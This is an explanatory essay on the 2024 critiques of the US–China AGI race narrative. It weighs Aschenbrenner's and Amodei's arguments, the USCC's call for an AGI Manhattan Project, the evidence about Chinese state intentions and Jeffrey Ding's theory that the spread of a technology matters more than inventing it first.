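# Early critiques of the US–China AGI race narrative, before DeepSeek

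## What did the AGI race narrative claim in 2024, and who disputed it?

The AGI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, and that the United States must get there first. It grew out of a vaguer American fear of losing an AI contest to China, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a long-standing critic of race talk, so it gives one side's account of the history. For several years the fear mostly concerned commerce and military uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some members of the Biden administration took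 up the more specific idea that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first might gain a permanent advantage. Two essays brought that idea to a wide public in 2024, and many of the critics were responding to one or the other.

### The terms

The definition of AGI above follows Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and one of the critics, adopts it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Other definitions differ. OpenAI's stated goal concerns economically valuable work, while a writer for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, means systems that automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) because he finds it imprecise and burdened with science fiction associations. He prefers "powerful AI", by which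 he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks with anything a person can use through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

The dispute depends partly on how "AGI" is defined. A government can want machines that do office work cheaply without wanting, or believing in, a machine that overturns the balance of power. Evidence that a country is interested in "AGI" therefore does little to resolve the dispute unless it is clear which of these the country means.

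The race narrative depends on AGI leading quickly to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) supposes that hundreds of millions of AGIs could take over AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which he calls an intelligence explosion. If this happened, a lead of a few months over a rival could become an enormous gap in capability.

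A decisive strategic advantage, a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. An essayist for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found Silicon Valley's views on AI easier to understand after learning the phrase. Aschenbrenner writes of "a decisive economic and military advantage" and means much the same thing.

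### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. On 4 June 2024, he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. Lawfare noted that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the essays' thesis. "The AGI race has begun," he writes in the introduction. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects the American government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argues for racing in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

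Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military power. By his account, the Iraqi army in the 1991 Gulf War matched or outnumbered the American-led coalition and had had ample time to dig in. The coalition destroyed it in a hundred-hour ground war, losing 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He attributes this to a technological lead of twenty or thirty years, and argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give as great an advantage. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, since better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. The claim about deterrence is conjecture. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War cannot support it, and Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of the science or the frictions that might slow it down.

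He then argues, more cautiously than in the introduction, that China could compete. He concedes that the best Chinese models of early 2024 were no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, but he worries about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He argues that China could outbuild the United States. Its factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, though these gave perhaps two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's. He expects electric power to be the tightest constraint on the largest computing clusters, and in a decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. He argues that China could also steal algorithms or trained weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), because American laboratories guarded them so badly.

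Aschenbrenner says he does not know the CCP's intentions, but proposes planning for an all-out Chinese effort anyway. His claim about Beijing is therefore mostly a forecast, so evidence that Chinese leaders had no AGI programme in 2024 weakens the popular version of the narrative much more than it weakens his.

He also presents safety as a reason to race. He regards the control of superhuman AI as an unsolved problem that people can solve given enough time, which a lead would provide. With a two-year lead, the United States could use part of it to work on safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, but with only two months it would have no margin and would "almost certainly" keep racing.

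He calls a treaty "fanciful". The nuclear reductions of the 1980s were stable, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive edge by cheating. If a few months' head start on superintelligence is decisive, one signatory could win with a secret crash programme, and each side would expect the other to try it. He would therefore offer China a bargain only once it is clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, in return for a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms.

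Aschenbrenner and the safety critics agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both think a close race would be about the worst way to build superintelligence. They disagree on whether a country that sets out to race can count on a comfortable lead or will only push its rival to follow closely.

### Amodei's entente strategy

*Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, is mostly about what powerful AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries if things went well. Critics responded to a few paragraphs in a section on peace and governance. There, Amodei sees no built-in reason for AI to favour democracy and some reason to fear it will favour autocrats, who rely on the propaganda and surveillance it is likely to improve. He concludes that democracies need to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

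Amodei's "current guess" at how to arrange this is an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a then forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use its AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of the benefits (the "carrot") to more and more countries in exchange for their support. This offer would be somewhat like the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The coalition's worst adversaries would become more isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and giving up competing. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies keep the position they held when the Soviet Union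 fell.

Amodei asks for less than Aschenbrenner because he thinks even a temporary advantage is worth having, though he hopes to make it last. He does not say that China is racing to AGI, or argue in this passage that the coalition could scale quickly and stay safe. He leaves out the safety argument deliberately, because the essay sketches a world in which the risks have not prevented a good outcome, but a reader who treats the entente as a plan has to find that argument elsewhere.

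### Separate claims, separate critics

People who spoke of a race in 2024 usually made several claims at once, and one can accept some of them while rejecting others. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a later paper for the Asia Society, Graylin similarly distinguishes the belief in a decisive race for AGI, the belief that the winner's advantage would be permanent, and the policy of maximum acceleration.

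China scholars disputed the claim that China is trying to build AGI first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace later summarized their case to Transformer, saying that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals about five years ahead. This objection concerns Beijing's aims but leaves open what Chinese companies want or could achieve.

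Even if China were racing as fast as it could, it would still be unclear whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has argued that with general-purpose technologies (those, like electricity, that raise productivity across many industries), a country's power depends more on how widely it adopts them than on whether it invented them. Some safety researchers also rejected the claim that the winner would gain a lasting advantage, arguing that a country that loses control of its superintelligence has no advantage to keep.

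The critics mainly disputed the claim that the United States can win safely. Tegmark answered Amodei by calling the contest a suicide race, which everyone loses if anyone finishes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, took a more conditional view. He wrote in *The Leopold Model* that much depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. If he shared Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment, many of his own conclusions would change, and if Aschenbrenner were pessimistic enough, his would too. Mowshowitz was also less ready to give up on alternatives to racing. His account of the disagreement seems the fairest, because it shows that a good part of the dispute is technical and can't be resolved by evidence about China.

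The claim that domestic rules would make America lose its lead came more from companies and investors than from the two essays. Aschenbrenner complains that permits hold up power plants and fears that a less cautious China could overtake the United States, but he was not campaigning against safety rules. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". Supporters of regulation disputed this, as did China specialists who pointed out that Chinese companies already worked under China's own AI rules.

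Writers who drew on international relations theory asked what would happen if governments believed the race narrative. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman, posting as Deogin (2024), argued that once a state sees supremacy in AGI as essential to its survival, it will race even without a real competitor. Hanania's title, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, raised the related worry that American essays might prompt China to race. Proof that China has since begun to race would not refute this objection, since the objection predicts it. But the objection is hard to test, because China might have begun to pursue AGI without being influenced by American essayists.

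Criticism of AI race talk began before 2024. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that the rhetoric of a race was dangerous in itself. Futerman built on 2023 work by Nathan Sears, who studied why great powers so often fail to deal with threats to all of humanity.

### From June 2024 to January 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Aschenbrenner releases *Situational Awareness* |
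| June 2024 | Mowshowitz replies in *The Leopold Model* |
| 15 July 2024 | Futerman posts *Against Aschenbrenner* |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, with the entente passage |
| October 2024 | Tegmark replies in *The Hopium Wars* |
| November 2024 | The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommends a "Manhattan Project" for AGI |
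| November 2024 | The Chinese company DeepSeek shows a preview of its R1 model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 in full; Donald Trump takes office |

The essays and the official recommendation are part of the same narrative. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), itself a study of how to set up such a national project, says the idea entered the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essay.

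R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025) reported that American stocks lost $1 trillion in a sell-off a week later, including about $600 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, and that Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also called it "a positive" that someone might have found a cheaper way to build AI. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) said the widespread belief that AI development takes many billions of dollars had apparently been shattered.

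The November preview had caused no such stir, although *Reasoning Revealed*, a report on it at the time, already rated the model comparable to an early version of o1 on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. R1's release in January therefore marked a bigger change in the argument than in Chinese capability. People who doubted the race had been able to point to the gap between American and Chinese models, which Aschenbrenner conceded, but now they had to explain R1 first. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that R1 "shows that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which he did on the day R1 was released.

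Sacks drew a broad conclusion from one model. R1 is good evidence of what a private Chinese company could do with limited resources. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state was seeking AGI, and it has no bearing on whether anyone could win such a race safely.

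## Was China trying to build AGI first?

On 19 November 2024, the USCC advised Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to AGI. The same day, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Someone could accept the commission's advice without holding any view about China's aims, but Helberg was making a factual claim about what China was doing, and critics asked for evidence.

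The Chinese state was trying to build AGI first only if its leaders wanted to reach it before the United States and were committing money, chips and people to that aim. Good Chinese models such as R1 don't prove that they were, and a country with mediocre models may still be trying as hard as it can.

### The commission's case

All twelve members of the USCC voted for its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's executive summary puts the AGI programme first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that the commissioners thought most important. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill defence orders before others.

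The commission presented its research on Chinese AI in a chapter of the full report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), and judged that China was having "mixed success". The United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models. The commission cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and a remark by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, that Chinese firms trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years. It also described China's long history of state technology drives, including Project 596, which built the country's atomic bomb in 1964. These findings are evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI and has run crash programmes before, but not that it had started one for AGI.

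Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the American programme, argued for it without saying that China had one. He said at a hearing that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government got to AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). After DeepSeek released R1, he explained to Axios (2025) that he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them that China had pulled ahead.

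Kuiken's argument is precautionary, so it doesn't depend on Helberg being right, but it does depend on what the precaution would cost. When Axios asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken agreed that there were risks and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. That answer assumes that one of the two governments will have it soon. If China was not trying to build AGI, the United States had more time than he allowed, and a crash programme was an expensive way to insure against a surprise. Better intelligence on Chinese laboratories would have been a much cheaper precaution.

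### Lovely's check of the report

The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the 793-page report on the day it came out. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, he wrote that AGI came up only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim.

The commission's chapter supports him. In it, the USCC discusses China's chips, cloud computing, models, data, researchers and military uses of AI at length, with hundreds of references, but mentions AGI only in the recommendation at the front. It explains China's motives in terms of economic growth, self-sufficiency and military power. For example, it quotes Premier Li Qiang's announcement of an "AI+" initiative to "transform traditional industries with digital technologies".

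Lovely also listed technical errors, which the chapter does contain. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company, and wrote that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text". He also objected, less convincingly, that the commission compared ChatGPT, a product, with GPT-4, a model that runs inside it. In at least one place, the commission was only repeating a boast by the Chinese company Baidu. Lovely himself was wrong to say that the report has 344 endnotes, since the chapter on technology alone has more than 620.

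The errors suggest that nobody who knew much about AI read the draft closely, but they have no bearing on what Beijing intended. The commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". As Lovely pointed out, a system can be as good as humans without surpassing the best of them. The first half describes AGI and the second something closer to superintelligence, so it's unclear what Congress would be funding, or what China would have to be doing to count as a competitor.

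### How much the silence proves

Lovely said he wasn't claiming that China was *not* rushing to build AGI. He asked why, if there was solid evidence, the commission had left it out. This is an argument from silence, so its strength depends on how likely the commission was to find and publish evidence of a Chinese programme if one existed.

Suppose that a Chinese crash programme would have left visible traces nine times out of ten. Finding none should then cut the odds of such a programme to about a tenth of what one had thought before. If a programme would have stayed hidden eight times out of ten, finding none should cut the odds by only a fifth. (Both sums assume that nobody would find traces of a programme that didn't exist.)

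The USCC was well placed to find evidence of a Chinese AGI project, which would have greatly strengthened the case for its first recommendation. According to its letter to Congress, it held six public hearings, including one on emerging technologies, heard from 59 expert witnesses in all, and received classified briefings.

But the commission may never have looked for a Chinese AGI programme. Kuiken, a commissioner, said that he had put the idea of a US programme "on the table" himself. AGI was absent from the chapter's research, so the recommendation seems to have come from him rather than from the staff's study of China. This reflects badly on the commission, which asked Congress for something on the scale of the atomic bomb project without investigating whether the US had a competitor. It also makes the commission's failure to mention a Chinese programme weak evidence that there wasn't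 one.

Another reason for caution is that the commission puts some of what it learns from briefings into a classified annex. I doubt that the annex contains proof of a Chinese programme, though. The commission doesn't list AI among its examples of briefing topics, and Kuiken probably wouldn't have urged his colleagues to act without waiting for the intelligence agencies if the agencies had already given them what they needed.

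Lovely showed that the commission Helberg sat on had offered no public support for his claim. But to show that the claim was false, critics needed evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted.

### The 2017 plan

American claims about a secret Chinese project predate the commission. According to a New Yorker story recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

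China published an AI plan in 2017, and Americans have cited its goal of leading the world by 2030 ever since. Lovely went back to the plan's wording. The State Council wrote that by 2030 China's AI theories, technologies and applications should reach "world-leading levels", making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" and laying a foundation for it to become an economic power. The State Council also called for fuller laws, regulations and ethical norms for AI. This is the language of industrial policy, and quoting only "lead the world in AI by 2030" makes the plan sound more like a bid for AGI than it was.

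Lovely then turned to the plan's target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by 2030. He gave this as about $190 billion "in today's dollars" and called it only a little more optimistic than a forecast by the data company Statista, which expected China's AI market to reach $155 billion by then. Converting at the 2017 exchange rate and adding seven years of American inflation gives roughly his figure, but that is an odd way to treat a target set in yuan. At the rate the USCC used, 7.25 yuan to the dollar, the target is about $138 billion, which helps his argument because it is below the forecast. But he left out the plan's second target, 10 trillion yuan for related industries, which makes the State Council look much more ambitious.

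Neither number is strong evidence about AGI, because a government could hope for human-level machines and still write a conventional sales target into an industrial plan. The plan's age matters more. It came out in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and people in many countries changed their minds about AI in between. The plan is useful for answering people who cite it as proof of a race, but it is poor evidence of what Xi Jinping thought in late 2024.

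Lovely's more recent evidence was thin. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party published a document that Matt Sheehan called the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the party's top leaders. In November, Xi reportedly described AI to Joe Biden as a "global challenge" and asked for more dialogue. Lovely was right to advise skepticism about such statements, because a government that was racing would have good reason to say the same things to a foreign president.

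### Steve Hsu's account

Steve Hsu, an American physicist, met investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai, so he might know more than the documents show. He described the meetings in a 2024 podcast. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, summarized Hsu's account in a comment on Lovely's article, and Lovely added the comment to the version in Obsolete.

In Gwern's summary, "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race." Chinese science rewarded safe, incremental work that others would cite, and discouraged riskier, more ambitious research. Given a clear objective and government orders, Chinese researchers could follow up other people's breakthroughs superbly. But nobody would risk a billion dollars on training a single model without enthusiastic backing from China's top leaders, who were thinking about chips, Taiwan and the country's ageing population. People felt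 a "quiet confidence" that if the Americans invented something important, China could catch up within a few years and make more money from it.

The account is detailed and plausible, and unlike official plans, it explains why ambitious people in a rich country might not pursue AGI. But it is weak testimony. Unnamed people in China made the claims to Hsu, who passed them on to Gwern, who added his own interpretations, so readers can't always tell whose view they are reading. Hsu also met only people who were willing to meet him. If China had a secret programme, its members would not have described it to a visiting American who hosted a podcast.

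Gwern thought the account interesting partly because Hsu is a "long-time China hawk" who has often predicted that China would overtake the West in science. We tend to believe witnesses who speak against their own views, but I don't think this account goes against Hsu's as much as Gwern supposed. In it, China still wins, by letting the Americans pay for the research and then selling the results more cheaply.

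Even if accurate, Hsu's account describes only 2024. If Chinese laboratories were waiting for a signal from the top, they might start quickly once they got it, as Aschenbrenner had feared when he wrote of the Party "waking up" to AGI. The account therefore supports his concern about what China might do later as much as it supports his critics' view of what it was doing at the time.

### Chinese organisations that did want AGI

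Some Chinese companies were pursuing AGI. Transformer, though sceptical of the race narrative, reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all stated AGI as an ambition. In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese outlet, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that AGI was the company's goal, and that it might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He said that DeepSeek was held back by the American ban on shipping advanced chips and had never been short of money. He also wanted Chinese companies to stop following others and make original discoveries. This is the opposite of the attitude Hsu described in the same year, so China as a whole can't have been content to follow.

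Liang was speaking for a private company funded by a hedge fund, and the plan he described in 2024 was his own. His ambition shows that Chinese engineers could want AGI as much as Americans did, but it does not show that the Chinese state wanted it. The difference between the company's goals and the state's may not last, since a government that notices a promising company can give it chips, money and orders.

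State-backed institutes are harder to dismiss. Beijing has an Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), so public money supported work explicitly described as AGI research. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have argued for years that such work deserves more attention. In 2022 they identified thirty Chinese institutions doing research that might lead to general AI, including machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. They considered this research part of the national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. They later argued that Chinese scientists were exploring alternatives to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and that Americans who watched only those models could miss a Chinese advance based on a different approach.

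This is the best evidence on the other side, because it concerns the state and research already under way. It refutes the claim that Beijing had no interest in AGI, but I don't think it shows a race. Fields as broad as machine learning cover much of AI research, and a similar search of American universities would also turn up a long list. Stronger evidence of a race would be signs that the government had picked a goal, set a date and moved resources away from other things.

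BIGAI also shows that Chinese scientists may picture AGI differently from Americans. Its head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that bigger language models trained with more computing power will lead to AGI. He thinks a generally intelligent machine must have a body and act in the physical world, and Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, agrees. A slow programme of research on robots is very different from Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. Zhu could still be right about the science, in which case the Americans would be pursuing the wrong approach.

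Language adds to the confusion. The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), which Transformer translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It suggests a tool with many uses and, less strongly than the English term, a machine that equals or replaces people. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. An American who reads "AGI" in the translation may think of superintelligence, but the Politburo may have been thinking of systems like ChatGPT, which had been released five months earlier.

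Context sometimes makes the term's meaning clear. Liang predicted that it would arrive within our lifetimes, so he plainly meant something more than general-purpose chatbots, which already existed. Official documents usually provide too little context to tell which meaning is intended.

### Later plans, money and computing power

The critics' account in 2024 implied that China's next big plans would be about using AI throughout the economy. Two plans have come out since, including the AI+ Initiative, which the government set out in full in 2025. Transformer calls it the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its drafters wanted to spread AI to as many industries as possible, much as the Internet+ initiative of 2015 was meant to spread the internet, and their most pressing concerns were growth and an ageing population. The National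 Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

The 2025 plan is better evidence than the 2017 plan, because by then China's leaders had more reason to put AGI at the centre of a public plan. They had seen R1's success and had had ample time to read the American commission's recommendation, but they still wrote the kind of plan that the critics expected.

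According to Transformer, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, says that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The article takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. That seems fair, since the plan could have set a target instead. Still, the AI+ Initiative did not use the term "general artificial intelligence", and it now appears in the main planning document for the rest of the decade. This brings China's stated policy slightly closer to what Helberg had claimed sixteen months earlier.

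A government can leave its aims out of published plans, so spending is also useful evidence. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, put investment in Chinese AI companies from 2014 to 2024 at about $86 billion, compared with $605 billion in the United States. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, including its public share sale, while Transformer notes that Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

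The gap is large, but neither comparison settles the question. The ITIF figures cover investments coming into companies, so they would miss the budget of a state laboratory, and choosing Zhipu as the example makes Chinese spending look small. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is a large sum, but the infrastructure was meant to serve all of Alibaba's cloud customers, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimates that American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres to pursue AGI.

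Low spending also doesn't show whether China wanted to build AGI. Chan himself says Chinese developers are pursuing efficiency and adoption because of "both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be foolish to bet everything on scale. If American export controls work as intended, China will spend less on giant models whether or not its leaders want AGI. Liang's complaint about chips suggests that at least one company would have bought many more if it could.

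How the government allocates the country's computing power may be a better test. A state set on training the world's most powerful model would concentrate its scarce chips in a few places and give them to one or two teams. Transformer calls this a necessary condition for a serious state effort to build AGI as Silicon Valley understands it, and finds that Beijing has made no concerted move to do it.

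The American commission's own research complicates this a little. The USCC reported that in 2021 China announced a national computing network to pool data centre capacity across the country. By June 2024 the government had put about $6.2 billion into a related programme to build data centres in the western provinces, where land and power are cheap. Companies and other investors had added more than $28.4 billion. At least sixteen local governments were offering companies subsidized time at large state-run data centres that had collected scarce advanced chips.

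The state was pooling computing power in order to distribute it. The network was supposed to give more users access for many purposes, and the local subsidies spread the chips among companies. The commission counted about fifty Chinese companies developing AI models in June 2024, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained the next month that the country had too many large language models and was wasting computing power on them. This is close to the reverse of a Manhattan Project, and I find it the most persuasive evidence that there was no state-led race in 2024, at least along the American route, because it comes from a body that wanted Congress to believe in the competition. It is weaker evidence about the alternatives that interest Hannas. A breakthrough in brain-inspired AI or robotics might not need a hundred thousand chips in one building, and a search for large clusters would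 not find the people working on it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Both "yet" and "appear" are well chosen. A government can change its mind much faster than it can build data centres, and the pooled network would make a new policy easier to carry out. If Chinese companies get many more advanced chips, from abroad or from Huawei, observers will be able to see whether Beijing keeps spreading them around.

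## Does being first to invent AI matter as much as spreading its use?

Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains lasting power from a technology such as electricity or AI by getting it into ordinary businesses, and that inventing it first matters much less. His work suggests that the Chinese government's tendency to share out its scarce advanced chips among many users may be sensible, though it would look foolish if the country that trains the first superhuman model wins everything. Ding's argument would count against the race narrative even if Xi Jinping had ordered a crash programme to build AGI, because Xi would be making the same mistake as the Americans by putting too much weight on being first.

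### Invention and adoption

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, as Britain supposedly did with cotton textiles. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an essay adapted from his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he writes that Chinese and American leaders think this way. Xi said in 2018 that mechanization, electrification and computing had each remade the world, and that AI and other breakthroughs were about to do so again. A commission created by Congress warned that the United States would soon lose its technological lead to China unless it prepared for an AI revolution.

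Ding says that a country's long-run political and military influence depends on whether it can keep its economy growing. General-purpose technologies can drive that growth because they keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and work well with other inventions. But they raise productivity only after many industries adopt them, which happens slowly. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a South China Morning Post interview, Ding said that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo, because engineers first had to develop complementary inventions such as steam turbines.

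Rivals can learn a basic invention much faster than a country can spread its use. Ding told the podcaster Kaiser Kuo, in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), that several advanced economies had competed for the lead in fundamental breakthroughs in past industrial revolutions, and that the country that used them most widely pulled ahead.

He therefore distinguishes a country's ability to produce inventions that are new to the world (innovation capacity) from its ability to spread and adopt inventions across its economy (diffusion capacity). People usually judge which country leads in technology by its patents, scientific papers and research spending, all of which measure innovation. If a country is much better at inventing than adopting, those measures will make it look stronger than it is.

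In his 2023 testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding grants that the pioneer of a new method has a head start in adopting it. Foreigners may also struggle to absorb an invention without the practical know-how of the people who made it. But trade, education and institutions for transferring technology affect adoption too, and latecomers sometimes adopt faster than pioneers. He cites a study in which measures of how widely people spread information about new products and processes tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patenting rates did.

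He also cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. Such a high share is unsurprising, because most rich countries are small and produce little of the world's knowledge. The estimate shows that a country can prosper without inventing much, but it doesn't rule out an extra gain for the country that invents.

Ding calls strong innovation combined with weak diffusion a "diffusion deficit", and uses the Soviet Union as his historical example. In the decades after the Second World War, analysts who judged the country by its scientific breakthroughs overestimated it. He argues that they would have assessed it in a more balanced way if they had asked how well Soviet industry adopted new technology.

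### How the United States overtook Britain

The opposite case is the United States in the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. It overtook Britain in productivity even though it did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery, and Germany had the celebrated chemists and a strong system of scientific education.

Ding's explanation begins with machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough for factories to make interchangeable parts. American companies adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry. By 1907 the United States had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany.

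He then argues that the machines spread faster there because far more Americans knew how to use them. Land-grant colleges, which states had founded with proceeds from federal land, and technical institutes trained many competent mechanical engineers rather than a small elite. Manufacturers also agreed on standards for screw threads and other components, so a part from one factory would fit a machine from another. In chemistry, American universities helped create the profession of chemical engineering. Chemical engineers shared a common language that they could apply to glass, ceramics, food, metals and petroleum, so American industry benefited greatly from a science in which Germany led.

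Ding uses the term "GPT skill infrastructure" for the education and training that widen the pool of engineers who can work with a particular technology. (GPT here stands for general-purpose technology and is unrelated to ChatGPT.) During the First Industrial Revolution, Britain's rivals had better schools for expert scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes, which held night lectures on applied mechanics for a much wider public. In the late twentieth century, the equivalent was the computer science degree. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further and faster through the American economy, and it was American productivity that boomed in the 1990s.

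The American case fits the theory well, but the horsepower figure shows only that American factories used more machines. High wages gave American factory owners a good reason to buy labour-saving machinery regardless of what the colleges taught. Ding's book also compares computerization and software engineering education across a larger set of countries, which better separates the effect of skills from everything else that made the United States unusual.

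### What the reviewers doubted

Several scholars raised doubts of this kind in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of four reviews with a reply from Ding. None of them defended the leading-sector theory. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University had once summarized the theory as the rise of great powers through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", a line quoted in FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. He now agreed with Ding that scholars had paid such sectors too much attention.

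Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, worried that the theory was partly circular. If the only sign of good skill infrastructure is that a technology spread, good infrastructure can't explain why it spread. They wanted Ding to say in advance which arrangements work. Ding conceded that he hadn't, but said the function of skill infrastructure had stayed the same even though the institutions had changed. He suggested that decentralized systems might do better because they respond faster to demand for new skills. That hypothesis still has to be tested, so governments can't yet use the theory to decide which schools to build for AI.

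Drezner complained that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy. Ding pointed to a method that counts how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. This problem matters less in the dispute about AI, because Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect AI to have even more uses than Ding does.

Drezner's other objections concerned politics. If adoption takes decades, leaders would have to invest now to benefit distant successors, and few do. He also said that the book ignored the people who lose from new technology and the trade-offs in helping it spread. Ding agreed that few people lobby for diffusion because its benefits are so dispersed. But he thought scholars could at least tell leaders what to avoid, such as turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he said his job was to find out how technological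 revolutions affect great powers, and he left it to politicians to act on the answer.

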